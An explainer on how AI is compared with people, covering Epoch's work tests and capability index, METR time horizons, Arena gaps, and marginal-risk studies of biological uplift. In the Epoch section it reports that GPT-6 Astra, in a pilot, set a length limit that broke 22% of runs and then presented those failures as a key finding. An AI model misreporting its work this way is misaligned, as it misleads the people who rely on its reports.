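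The disagreement is largely about the reference population. Yudkowsky's map is the right one for claims about every AI that anyone could ever build, and his warning against generalising holds for those claims. For claims about the models that companies sell today, the relevant population is a few dozen systems with similar designs and overlapping training text. The huge size of the space of possible minds does not imply that those systems must be utterly alien.

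Training a language model on human text doesn't guarantee that it will have human motives. In *The space of minds* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy agrees with Yudkowsky that animal intelligence is a single point or small cloud in a large space. He stresses that evolution shaped animals to survive in a dangerous physical world and gave them strong drives for power and status, while very different pressures shape language models. A model could know nearly everything people have written about fear without having anything that works like fear. We have to study the model to find out whether it does.

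The Riemann proof illustrates how a system can be familiar in one respect and strange in another. A number theorist quoted in Quanta said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the past fifty years, all of it human work. The version written out for people ran to more than 250,000 pages, and nobody yet understands the proof as a whole.

The benchmark data have a similar mixture. A person who can solve a doctoral-level chemistry problem can almost certainly answer a simple question about where an object will fall, but AI models have often managed the first and failed the second. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab had to remove eight benchmarks because a single line from the village idiot to Einstein can't represent a mind that is better than Einstein at some tasks and worse than the village idiot at others. Those eight benchmarks are therefore some of its best evidence of how unlike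 people these models are.

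## How far apart are the leading models, and how far from skilled workers?

Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the strongest public models from Anthropic and OpenAI, roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined benchmark score from the research group Epoch AI. But on tasks from Epoch's own work, Fable averaged 82% and Astra 65%, as Hong (2026) reported in November in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* A score of 100% would mean that a model's output met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, and none of the six models tested met it on any task. The gap between the two leaders therefore depends on whether they are compared by the index, by average task score, or by the number of tasks that met Epoch's standard.

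### Epoch's tests on its own work

Staff at Epoch AI had doubts about using benchmarks to predict when AI will do people's jobs. Anson Ho called that approach fundamentally flawed in *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) and tried giving AI his own tasks instead, but it failed all of them. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviewed three benchmarks of paid digital work and found the tasks so self-contained that high scores would not mean AI could do a whole job.

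Epoch ran a larger test in October, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*. Epoch gave six models 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centres, and the design of new research. The models had a workspace, a Google account and about as much context as a new employee would. Each model had one attempt per task and no human help.

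The score is the share of checklist items that the output satisfied, using the checklist Epoch would apply to an employee's work. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led the October round with 65% each. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, warn that this does not mean AI is 65% of the way to automating the work, because the models may be satisfying the easier items. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set a text-length limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. Epoch would have rejected or revised every output if a person had submitted it.

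An average score and a count of finished tasks can rank models in opposite orders. Suppose one model satisfies 80% of the checklist on each of ten tasks, while another satisfies all of it on five tasks and 30% on the other five. The first has the higher average, 80% to 65%, but an employer could hand over five tasks to the second and none to the first. In November, none of the six models finished a task, so the gap between Fable and Astra appears only on the checklist scale.

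The zero also depends on which tasks Epoch kept. Before the October round, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. A test that excludes the tasks models have mastered will always show models falling short. It shows which work still needs people, but not how much of the original job AI has taken over.

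A set of 11 tasks is also small. Each task contributes about 9 points to the average, so two tasks that one model gets entirely right and the other entirely wrong are enough to produce a 17-point gap. If the difference between two equally good models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 30 points, chance would produce a gap of at least 17 points, in either direction, about 6% of the time. With one attempt per task, it is also hard to tell whether a model can't do a task or had a bad run.

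Other tests of work rank the models differently. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. Fable's lead at Epoch is good evidence for an organisation that does similar work, but not for a general ranking.

Epoch relied on people to grade the work because Hong found that models preferred their own output to better work by people. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* adds that a grader has to open a project's files in professional software and inspect them, which is the kind of computer use that today's AI agents are worst at. It also cites OpenAI's finding, on a benchmark called GDPval, that an automated grader agreed with human experts about 5 percentage points less often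 than the experts agreed with each other. Epoch's human grading is limited too, because it reflects one employer's standard. When Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart and an Epoch designer produced a clean one, the designer had the advantage of knowing the house style, although the model had seen many examples of it.

Even within Epoch's results, the conclusion depends on which workers the models are compared with. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre, but no model reached the level of an employee on any task. A manager could reasonably use either Claude model instead of hiring a contractor for that analysis.

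### How Epoch turns 41 benchmarks into one score

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, draws on 41 benchmarks, Epoch AI explains. Two models may have taken none of the same tests, but other models that took tests from both sets provide a link. As Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index* describes, a model counts as more capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, and a benchmark counts as harder if capable models do badly on it. Epoch therefore has to estimate capability and difficulty together. It looks for the values that best fit

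expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and s is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%.

The scale's zero is arbitrary because the formula depends only on C − D. Adding 1,000 to every capability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. The unit is also arbitrary, because doubling every C and D and halving every s would give the same predictions. Epoch fixed both by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

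On 23 October the index had GPT-6 Astra at 169, which is 13% above GPT-5. If Epoch had set its two reference models at 30 and 50 rather than 130 and 150, the same test results would have put Astra at 69, or 38% above GPT-5. These percentages depend on the choice of scale, so they don't measure how much more capable Astra is, just as 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. The gaps between models can still be compared with each other. On either scale, Astra leads GPT-5 by 19 points and GPT-5 leads Claude 3.5 Sonnet by 20, so the two gaps are nearly equal.

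Epoch AI writes that a 10-point jump should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on the scale. That follows from the choice of curve, not from the test results. A statistician could stretch the top of the scale and adjust the curve to match. The new curve would fit the data just as well, but recent gains would look larger than earlier ones.

Scores also move without any change in the model, because Epoch refits the whole index whenever new results arrive. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. In Mantell and Stewart's October figures, they had 169 and 166. Astra led by two or three points within each source, but taking one model's score from each would give a gap of either zero or five points. Superforecasters' scores on the forecasting benchmark had the same problem.

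A single overall score also does not show how models differ by subject. Lee reports that Fable 5.1 led GPT-6 Astra by 167 to 164 on software engineering, the reverse of their overall order, while Astra set a record of 170 on mathematics. The subject scores use the general scale, so a mathematics score of 170 means that the model did as well on mathematics as Epoch would expect from a model with a general score of 170.

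The tie between Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra doesn't conflict with the 17-point gap. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI #195* that Astra matches Fable on the ECI but trails it by three points on a rival index from the company Artificial Analysis. These indexes average tests that are mostly easy to grade, while Epoch's October round found that models do worst on open-ended tasks that need judgement. Models that tie on easily graded tests may still differ on these tasks.

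### American and Chinese models, closed and open models

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures the gaps between groups of models with scores from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into ratings much like chess ratings, so the formula for a chess player's expected score also gives the share of votes the higher-rated model should win, counting a tie as half. The table adds these win rates to the AI Index figures. Open models can be downloaded by anyone, and the rest are closed.

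| Best models compared | Date | Gap in Arena points | Gap as a percentage | Leader's expected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed and open | May 2023 | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| Closed and open | August 2024 | 7 | 0.5% | 51% |
| Closed and open | March 2026 | 49 | 3.4% | 57% |
| American and Chinese | February 2025 | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| American and Chinese | March 2026 | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |

The percentages are as arbitrary as ratios of ECI scores. In March 2026 the top American model had 1,503 points and the top Chinese model 1,464, a lead of 2.7%. If Arena subtracted 1,000 from every rating, the lead would be 8.4%, but the win rates would stay the same. The percentage also depends on which score is the divisor. The AI Index gives the gap between closed and open models as 3.4% in one place and 3.3% in another, because it divides the 49-point gap by the lower score in the first case and the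 higher score in the second.

Stanford HAI's AI Index says the gap between American and Chinese models has "effectively closed" and the gap between closed and open models has reopened. But the two gaps are nearly the same size: the top American model has a 56% win rate against the top Chinese one, and the top closed model has a 57% win rate against the top open one. The descriptions differ because the report compares the American lead with the much larger lead of 2023, and the closed models' lead with its low point in August 2024. The American lead had also grown over the previous year, from 5 points to 39, so it reopened too if the baseline is February 2025.

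A win rate measures only the preferences of the people who vote, on the questions they ask. If both models answer an ordinary request well, voters will split nearly evenly, even if one model is far better at a week-long research project. A win rate of 56% therefore shows that Arena's voters only slightly prefer the American model's answers, not that the two models can do nearly the same work. In an analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues (2025) argue that companies can also gain an advantage by trying out several versions of a model on the site.

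A third way to state a gap is in months of delay. Mantell and Stewart compare open and closed models on a version of the ECI for cybersecurity. In October the best open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 160, and the best closed models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 171. To convert this 11-point gap to months, Epoch checked when closed models had reached about 160. GPT-5.4 scored 157 in March and GPT-5.5 scored 162 in April, so the open model was six to seven months behind.

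A gap measured in months is easy to understand, but it depends on how fast the leader improves. In April another closed model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 165, raising the best closed score by eight points in about a month. Two open models scoring 158 and 164 would therefore have been almost equally far behind in months, despite being six points apart. The gap in months also measures how long ago the leaders were at the follower's level, so it doesn't show how long the follower will need to reach theirs.

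The figure is still the most useful of the three for planning defences against hackers. If closed models gain a dangerous ability, defenders can expect roughly six to seven months before anyone can download a model that has it too. They may have somewhat longer, because Epoch sees some evidence that developers of open models tune them more aggressively for benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is. Mantell and Stewart also caution that some of the cybersecurity scores come from only a few tests.

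### A steady delay and a shrinking gap

A trailing lab can seem to catch up on a benchmark without getting any closer to the leader. Suppose the leading lab's models gain 10 ECI points every six months and another lab is always six months behind. Both labs test their models on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a steepness of 0.2, and the leader starts at an ECI of 150.

| Month | Leader's score | Follower's score | Gap in benchmark points | Follower's errors for each of the leader's | Delay |
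|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 11.9% | 38.1 | 1.8 | 6 months |
| 6 | 88.1% | 50.0% | 38.1 | 4.2 | 6 months |
| 12 | 98.2% | 88.1% | 10.1 | 6.6 | 6 months |
| 18 | 99.8% | 98.2% | 1.6 | 7.3 | 6 months |

The gap falls from 38 benchmark points to less than two because the leader has few questions left to get right. The delay and the 10-point distance on the ECI stay constant. The ratio of the follower's errors to the leader's grows because the leader's errors fall by a larger proportion. Depending on the measure, the follower could accurately be described as nearly catching up, staying the same distance behind or falling further behind.

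The error ratio deserves some weight when mistakes have serious consequences, for example when a model reviews thousands of contracts. But it becomes unreliable near a perfect score, where a few errors in the answer key can outnumber the leading model's real mistakes. The delay becomes unreliable too, because when both models score above 98%, a half-point difference can correspond to several months. The benchmark can then no longer show which model is ahead.

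The differences reappear on a harder test. Mantell and Stewart describe a benchmark based on the strategy game Slay the Spire. At the basic difficulty, the best models won more than 90% of runs, and GPT-6 Astra won 98%. At the highest difficulty, GPT-6.1 Sol won 20%, Astra won 17%, and the other models won almost none. Top human players win an estimated 85% of runs at that level, 68 points more than Astra, whereas at the basic difficulty they could lead Astra by at most 2 points.

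### Measuring ability by the length of a task

The research organisation METR measures AI against human working time instead of using percentages. A model's time horizon is the length of task, timed on people, that the model completes in half of its attempts. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks, mostly in software, that took people from a few seconds to many hours.

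They first timed skilled people on the tasks and averaged the times of those who succeeded. Each model then attempted the same tasks several times. For each model, they fitted a curve that relates its success to the human time t:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the time horizon, the task length t at which the model has a 50% chance of success, and b sets how quickly that chance falls as tasks get longer. If h is one hour and b is 0.86, the model succeeds on 80% of 12-minute tasks, 50% of one-hour tasks and 20% of five-hour tasks. The model's horizon is therefore one hour or 12 minutes, depending on whether its user can accept failure half the time or only one time in five.

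A model with a one-hour horizon may need only minutes for a task that takes a person an hour. It can't necessarily do every hour-long task in someone's job, because the test tasks were cleaner than most real work, with clear instructions and a way to check success. Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier tasks.

METR estimated a time horizon of about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models of early 2025, and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In February 2026, it estimated about 14.5 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which several newer models have since overtaken. The 95% range was 6 to 98 hours, and METR warned that the estimate was extremely noisy because the model could already do nearly all the test tasks.

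*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures a related time horizon, on tasks the model has to answer without first writing out its reasoning, so the result isn't comparable with METR's. Astra did so well that this measurement hit the same ceiling, and the estimate is only a range, from 8 minutes to an hour. Even the low end is above 7 minutes, which the same researchers had predicted these horizons could exceed by 2028.

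### Time horizons on logarithmic and linear axes

METR's best-known chart has a logarithmic vertical axis, so the step from 15 to 30 minutes is as tall as the step from 8 to 16 hours, and steady doubling appears as a straight line. On a linear axis, the same data form a curve that stays near zero and then rises steeply.

If a horizon starts at 15 minutes and doubles every seven months, it reaches 16 hours after three and a half years. On a linear axis from 0 to 16 hours, the first half of that period takes up only the bottom eighth of the chart, and the last seven months take up the top half. Steady doubling produces this steep rise wherever the data ends, so the rise isn't evidence of a recent acceleration, though a reader might take it for one. If the chart and its axis stopped at two hours, the last seven months would still take up half the height. On a logarithmic axis, a real acceleration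 would make the line steeper.

The logarithmic axis can also mislead, because it makes large differences in hours look small. METR's range for Claude Opus 4.6 spans about four doublings, which looks like a moderate error bar on a chart that covers seven years of progress. On a linear axis from 0 to 100 hours, it would fill 92% of the height, making it obvious that the model's horizon could be less than a working day or more than two working weeks. A linear axis is therefore better for judging how much work is at stake, although changes in pace are easier to see on a logarithmic one.

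The ECI's unit also reflects a choice of scale. Epoch AI noted that when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points roughly matched one doubling of METR's time horizon. If that relation held throughout, one gain of 20 points could take the horizon from 1 hour to 16, and the next from 16 hours to 256. The two gains would be equal on the index, but the second would be 16 times as large in hours. Steady progress on the ECI would therefore look like rapid acceleration on a linear chart of the same models' time horizons.

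### Contractors and maintainers

The human times depend on who does the work. Kwa and colleagues also tried the method on a small number of real problems from METR's own software, and contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix them as the people who maintained the code. The contractors were competent programmers, but they first had to learn how the code worked.

If the same factor applied throughout, a model with a one-hour horizon in contractors' time would have a horizon of 3 to 12 minutes in maintainers' time. Kwa and colleagues found that models' success on these problems fitted the contractors' times better than the maintainers', and suggested that a time horizon describes the work of someone who knows little about the project. That makes sense, because a model also starts without the knowledge a maintainer has built up over years. The factor might be much smaller for the main set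 of tasks, since most of them need little knowledge of a particular project.

Dividing every human time by the same number moves the line down on a logarithmic chart without changing its slope. Horizons would still double every seven months whichever group METR timed, but the date when AI reaches a particular level depends on the group. Dividing by 5 delays that date by 2.3 doublings, or 16 months at that pace, and dividing by 18 delays it by 4.2 doublings, or 29 months. A forecast of when AI will handle a maintainer's full working day could therefore be more than two years too early if it relies on contractors' times.

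The slope would also change if the factor depended on the length of the task. If a contractor needed two hours to learn the code for any task and then worked as fast as a maintainer, a 10-minute fix for a maintainer would take the contractor 13 times as long, but an 8-hour job would take only 1.25 times as long. An increase in AI's horizon from 2 hours 10 minutes to 10 hours of contractors' time, just over two doublings, would then be an increase from 10 minutes to 8 hours of maintainers' time, more than five doublings. AI would be catching up with maintainers faster than the published trend suggests, but would have started much further behind.

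## How much danger does a model add, and compared with what?

A very capable model may add little danger if people could already do the same harm without it, and a weaker one may add a lot if it is the first to offer a particular kind of help. Marginal risk is the harm a model adds beyond what people could do without it:

marginal risk = expected harm with the model − expected harm without it

Expected harm depends on how many people attempt something harmful, how likely they are to succeed, and how much damage each success does. Most studies measure only what researchers call uplift, which is the chance of success with the model minus the chance under a baseline. The baseline could be a world with no AI at all or one in which a rival already sells a similar model.

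### Marginal risk and open models

The idea became prominent in the debate over whether developers should let anyone download their models. *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) recounts that an early policy brief urged people to compare open models with closed ones or with existing technology. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) turned this advice into a six-step framework. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, then describes the risk that exists without open models, and the existing defences. The analyst then gives evidence of the added risk, considers how hard it would be to defend against, and states the remaining uncertainties.

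Kapoor and colleagues checked seven published analyses of misuse and found six of them incomplete. They also applied the framework to two threats. They judged the added risk to be low for finding software vulnerabilities, because attackers already had automated tools and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Photoshop had long made such images possible, but open models let people with no skill make them of anyone they chose.

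Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that people can't use the framework alone to decide whether to release a model, because it doesn't weigh the added risk against the benefits. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) adds that a comparison on release day isn't enough, because other people can later retrain an open model and weaken its safeguards. For the same reason, a closed model of equal ability is a poor baseline for an open one. The closed model's developer can monitor how people use it and cut off access.

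### Virologists, novices and a written test

Biological weapons are the most closely studied case. The Virology Capabilities Test, published in 2025, consists of practical questions about what has gone wrong in a virology experiment and how to fix it. OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026).

The test requires respondents to pick out every correct statement from a list, and the experts averaged only 22%, so a model could beat nearly all of them while getting most questions wrong. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish. Beam's developers left out 172 of the 279 questions because those questions require images, so Beam's score isn't comparable with results on the full test.

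We can't tell how much a model helps non-experts from the fact that it outscores experts. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, tested this with 57 novices, who worked at a computer on eight sets of biology tasks. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between having access to several models and having access only to the web. The other 47 had a scientific or technical background, and each was assigned to one condition, usually for a single task.

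With models, the novices got about 17% of the answers right, compared with 5% for those with only the web. The study's headline result is that they were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but this is a ratio of odds (right answers to wrong ones), and the accuracies differ by a factor of about 3.4. On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 5.1% with the web and 27.7% with models, above the experts' 22.2%. But the experts had to work without models, so this doesn't show that a novice with a model would beat an expert with one.

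On one set of tasks the advantage disappeared: the web group scored 58.2% and the model group 53.4%. Both groups had received a published paper on the subject. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the paper gave much of the help a model would otherwise have given, in which case a stronger baseline removed the advantage. The evidence is weak, though, because the instructions for these tasks accidentally omitted a section and some models refused to help.

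### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest trial of physical laboratory work found much less. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), the research group Active Site randomly assigned 153 people with minimal laboratory experience to two groups. In one, 77 people had the web and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters off. The other 76 people had only the web, and the organisers blocked AI tools, including the summaries in search engines.

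Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions on five tasks that together represent the skills needed to produce a virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model. The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people (5.2%) did so with models, and five (6.6%) did so without.

The success rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

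Other results lean towards a modest benefit. Of the people with models, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of those without, a difference just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly every session, but this is weak evidence because it was one of several comparisons. The model group also had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 smaller steps the team tracked.

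After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues ran an unplanned analysis that combined the evidence from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that access to AI models makes success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the effect is positive. Although unplanned, this analysis uses far more of the data than a comparison based on the nine completed workflows. AI models probably helped a little, but they may not have helped at all, and they are unlikely to have tripled the success rate on a typical task.

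### What a null result can rule out

Active Site had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Far fewer people succeeded, which left the trial with little statistical power, the chance of detecting a real effect. If models doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, raising the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%, a trial of this size would detect the effect only 36% of the time. It would miss even a tripling of the odds about one time in four.

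Earlier trials were mostly smaller. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists one with 15 teams, one with 30 experts, and laboratory trials with eight and ten people, none of which found a significant benefit. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds an OpenAI study of 100 people, in which GPT-4 gave at most a mild, non-significant advantage over the web. These results are weak evidence that models don't help, because most of the trials could have detected only a very large effect and the models tested are now well out of date.

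The Active Site result is still useful because its interval excludes the tenfold increases that some people might have feared based on the test scores. Experts and superforecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The result surprised most of these forecasters, and METR reports that several people somewhat lowered their estimates of current risk.

The risk of harm may also increase by less than the uplift measured in a laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a finding of fivefold uplift in a future repeat of the trial with a doubling of the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. They evidently expected other obstacles to limit the added risk, or much of the risk to come from people who need no help from a model.

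### Why models beat experts but barely helped novices

The test and the trial don't contradict each other, because they compare different things. The test compares a model with an expert on a well-written question, while the trial compares a novice who has a model with one who doesn't, on work that takes weeks and requires manual skill.

A trial can fail to detect a large gain in knowledge when few people can carry out a correct plan. In a hypothetical example, half of all novices can work out a correct plan from the web, and 13% of those with a correct plan can carry it out, so 6.5% succeed overall. If a model raises the share with a correct plan to 90% but doesn't improve their ability to carry it out, 11.7% succeed. Although the model nearly doubles the success rate, a trial like Active Site's would miss the effect more than half the time.

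Novices also don't know what to ask. An expert wrote each test question and included the relevant details, but a beginner may not notice which details matter or recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded a picture of their work. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, so the web was a strong baseline for learning hands-on tasks.

The models also gave bad advice. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examines the participants' notebooks and chat records for one of the tasks. The original analysis counted 56 people in the model arm as having chosen the right materials. Only 12 of them (21%) finished the task, which suggested that most had failed for lack of practical skill. According to the notebooks, only 29 people had used a plan that could work, so the completion rate among those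 with a workable plan was 12 out of 29, or 41%.

Practical skill may therefore have been less of an obstacle than it first appeared, although some people with bad plans would surely have failed anyway. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial is a poor guide to current models and probably understates their uplift.

METR says that four new leading models came out while the trial was running. A written test is easy to repeat on each new model, but a trial takes months, and this one cost $1.9 million. METR's author, who worked on the trial, proposes running one about twice a year to check how informative the written tests are, and relying on the tests in between. That is reasonable for closed models, whose developers can tighten safeguards if a trial finds a danger. It offers much less protection for open models, because nobody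 can recall them after release.

### Five baselines for one model

The web is only one possible baseline. In this invented example, 10% of people who use a new model succeed at a harmful task.

| Baseline | Success rate with the baseline | What the new model adds | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tools | 1% | +9 points | How useful is the model's help in itself? |
| Web search | 5% | +5 points | Does it help more than the web does? |
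| A model from a few years ago | 7% | +3 points | How much has AI added since then? |
| A rival's model, already released | 10% | 0 | Does this release make things worse today? |
| An expert adviser | 30% | −20 points | Can it replace scarce expertise? |

A critic could call the model ten times as dangerous as having no tools, and its developer could reply that releasing it changes nothing. Both would be right about the success rates. The row for no tools is the least useful, since almost anyone planning an attack can search the web. The expert row is useful only if few attackers could recruit an expert. In that case, the model may be the best help they can get, even if it is still worse than an expert.

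AI companies use several of these baselines. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has one threshold for models that could significantly help people with a basic technical background make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, but it doesn't specify a baseline for that threshold. Another threshold, for novel weapons, combines two baselines. It applies if a model lets a well-funded team do what would otherwise require one of a small number of world-leading specialists, and a footnote says "otherwise" could mean, for example, in a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

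OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework uses the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, as the baseline for judging whether a model gives novices meaningful additional help. Google DeepMind's September 2025 Frontier Safety Framework refers to "additional expected harm", another term for marginal risk.

The companies' published test results more often use the web and experts as baselines. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* reports that in Anthropic's trials, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as people without it, and people with Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.70 times as high. When OpenAI compared GPT-5.3 Codex with experts on questions about laboratory protocols, the model scored 43.8% and the experts 54%. The experts did better here, unlike in the virology test, so whether models outperform experts also depends on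 the test.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends comparing open models with existing tools and with closed models that are already available, but notes that most current evaluations don't do this systematically. Using a rival's released model as the baseline most directly tests whether a release changes anything. But two current models are likely to differ much less from each other than from the web, so a trial would need many more people to detect the difference.

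A baseline fixed in the past doesn't change when a rival releases a new model, but it becomes a poorer guide to the present every year. This has been true of the human forecasts on ForecastBench, which were made in 2024. A past baseline may also be impossible to recreate, since nobody can restore the web of 2021 or recruit people who have never used a chatbot.

### When a rival has already released a similar model

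In the 2025 version of its framework, OpenAI reserved the right to change its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. The clause may not last, since Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI is rewriting the framework.

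The argument for such a clause is based on marginal risk. Safeguards have drawbacks, such as refusing legitimate questions from biologists. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model, the safeguards prevent little harm. A company that keeps its safeguards may also lose customers to a careless rival.

Anthropic's earlier policy promised to bring the risk from its own models down to an acceptable level whatever other companies did. It now argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak protections, the careless developers would set the pace and the world could be less safe. It therefore separates what it will do regardless, including keeping its current protections against known biological weapons, from stricter measures it recommends for the whole industry. It has also made some commitments that apply only if it is confident that its competitors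 are taking the same measures. Unlike OpenAI's clause, which would loosen safeguards if a rival were careless, these commitments would tighten them if rivals were careful.

The argument about marginal risk is sound for one company that can't influence the others, but it fails for the industry as a whole. Consider two companies that each release a model, where having either or both raises an attacker's chance of success from 5% to 10%. Each company's marginal risk is zero, because withdrawing its model alone would leave the chance at 10%, but withdrawing both would lower it to 5%.

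The same thing can happen over time, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next. Suppose the industry accepts any model that raises an attacker's chance of success by no more than a tenth over the best model already available. The chance starts at 5%, and the first release raises it to 5.5%, which looks negligible. After 12 such releases it is 15.7% (5% × 1.1^12), more than three times the starting chance, and every developer has followed the rule. If the limit had instead been a 50% increase over the original 5%, or 7.5%, the fifth release would have broken it, at 8.1%.

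Small increases are also nearly impossible to measure. A trial would need about 31,000 people in each arm to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 5.5% at the usual significance level, but only about 125 per arm to detect the whole rise from 5% to 15.7%. A developer that compares each model only with the previous one will therefore almost always find no significant difference, even while the total risk is growing quickly.

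OpenAI's conditions don't fully prevent this. Checking that an adjustment adds little to overall risk means comparing it with a world where the rival's model is already out. Staying more protective than the rival sets a minimum level of protection, but that minimum depends on the safeguards of the least careful developer.

A fixed baseline, such as Anthropic's 2023 models, guards better against accumulated risk than a baseline of current models, but it can't show whether a particular release makes things worse. A developer can use the fixed baseline to decide when a class of models needs protection, and the current one to estimate what a single release would change. It can also publish the total risk, as Anthropic now does in regular Risk Reports. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* describes the reports' aim as candour about overall risk, even when a model adds little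 to what rivals already offer.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, welcomes these reports and hopes other companies will adopt them, but notes that they still rely largely on what a company reports about itself. GovAI also worries that competitors will use Anthropic's policy change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. If they did, the next company to compare itself with its rivals would have a lower standard to meet.

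## What a report of a comparison should state

Anthropic gives no explicit baseline for one of its thresholds on chemical and biological weapons. Omissions like this are common in published comparisons between AI and people. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 115 human baselines from studies of large general-purpose models, using a checklist based on research about measurement and AI evaluation. The checklist covers how researchers design, carry out and report a human baseline. According to the paper's plain-language summary, most of the comparisons "aren't very trustworthy". Many studies tested too few people, and others gave people and AI effectively different tasks.

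### What published baselines leave out

In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked 101 papers that introduced tests of AI on questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without saying how many people took the test. Only one paper mentioned a time limit for the people, and only one gave their screen resolution. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (2026) found similar gaps in language research that relies on people to judge long texts, where 15% of papers left out the sample size, 23% left out the number of judges, and none calculated in advance how large a sample they needed.

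Kang and colleagues gave 960 image questions to 153 people under different viewing conditions. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and then read the question got 66.9% right. Those who read the question first and looked for as long as they liked got 81.0%. Of 20 AI models, 13 beat the people who had a brief glimpse, but only six beat the people who had unlimited time. The other seven models were better than people in the first comparison and worse in the second, with the same answers.

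Published scores can be even further apart. The usual human baseline for V\*, a test of finding small details in large images, is 98.95%. In Kang and colleagues' study, people got at most 60.6% on a sample of the same questions, even though each question had only two possible answers. Fixed-size screens may have made some details impossible to see. A model that scored 80% would look far worse than people on the first baseline and far better on the second.

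### Eight things to state

Anyone who compares AI with people should do the following.

1. Name the claim and the decision it serves. The decision determines which baseline is relevant. An employer who wants to replace a worker needs a different comparison from one who wants to give that worker an assistant.
2. Name the reference population and its date. "Humans" could mean online workers, specialists or one gifted student, and any of these groups may do better or worse a few years later.
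3. Compare like with like. One model belongs beside one person, and a group of models beside a group of people, with the same questions, time and tools. Otherwise the result mixes a difference in ability with a difference in conditions.
4. Give the null comparison. Without it, a reader can't tell whether a similarity of 0.8 or an agreement of 82% is remarkable.
5. Show the human distribution as well as its mean. A model can beat the average person and still lose to a third of people.
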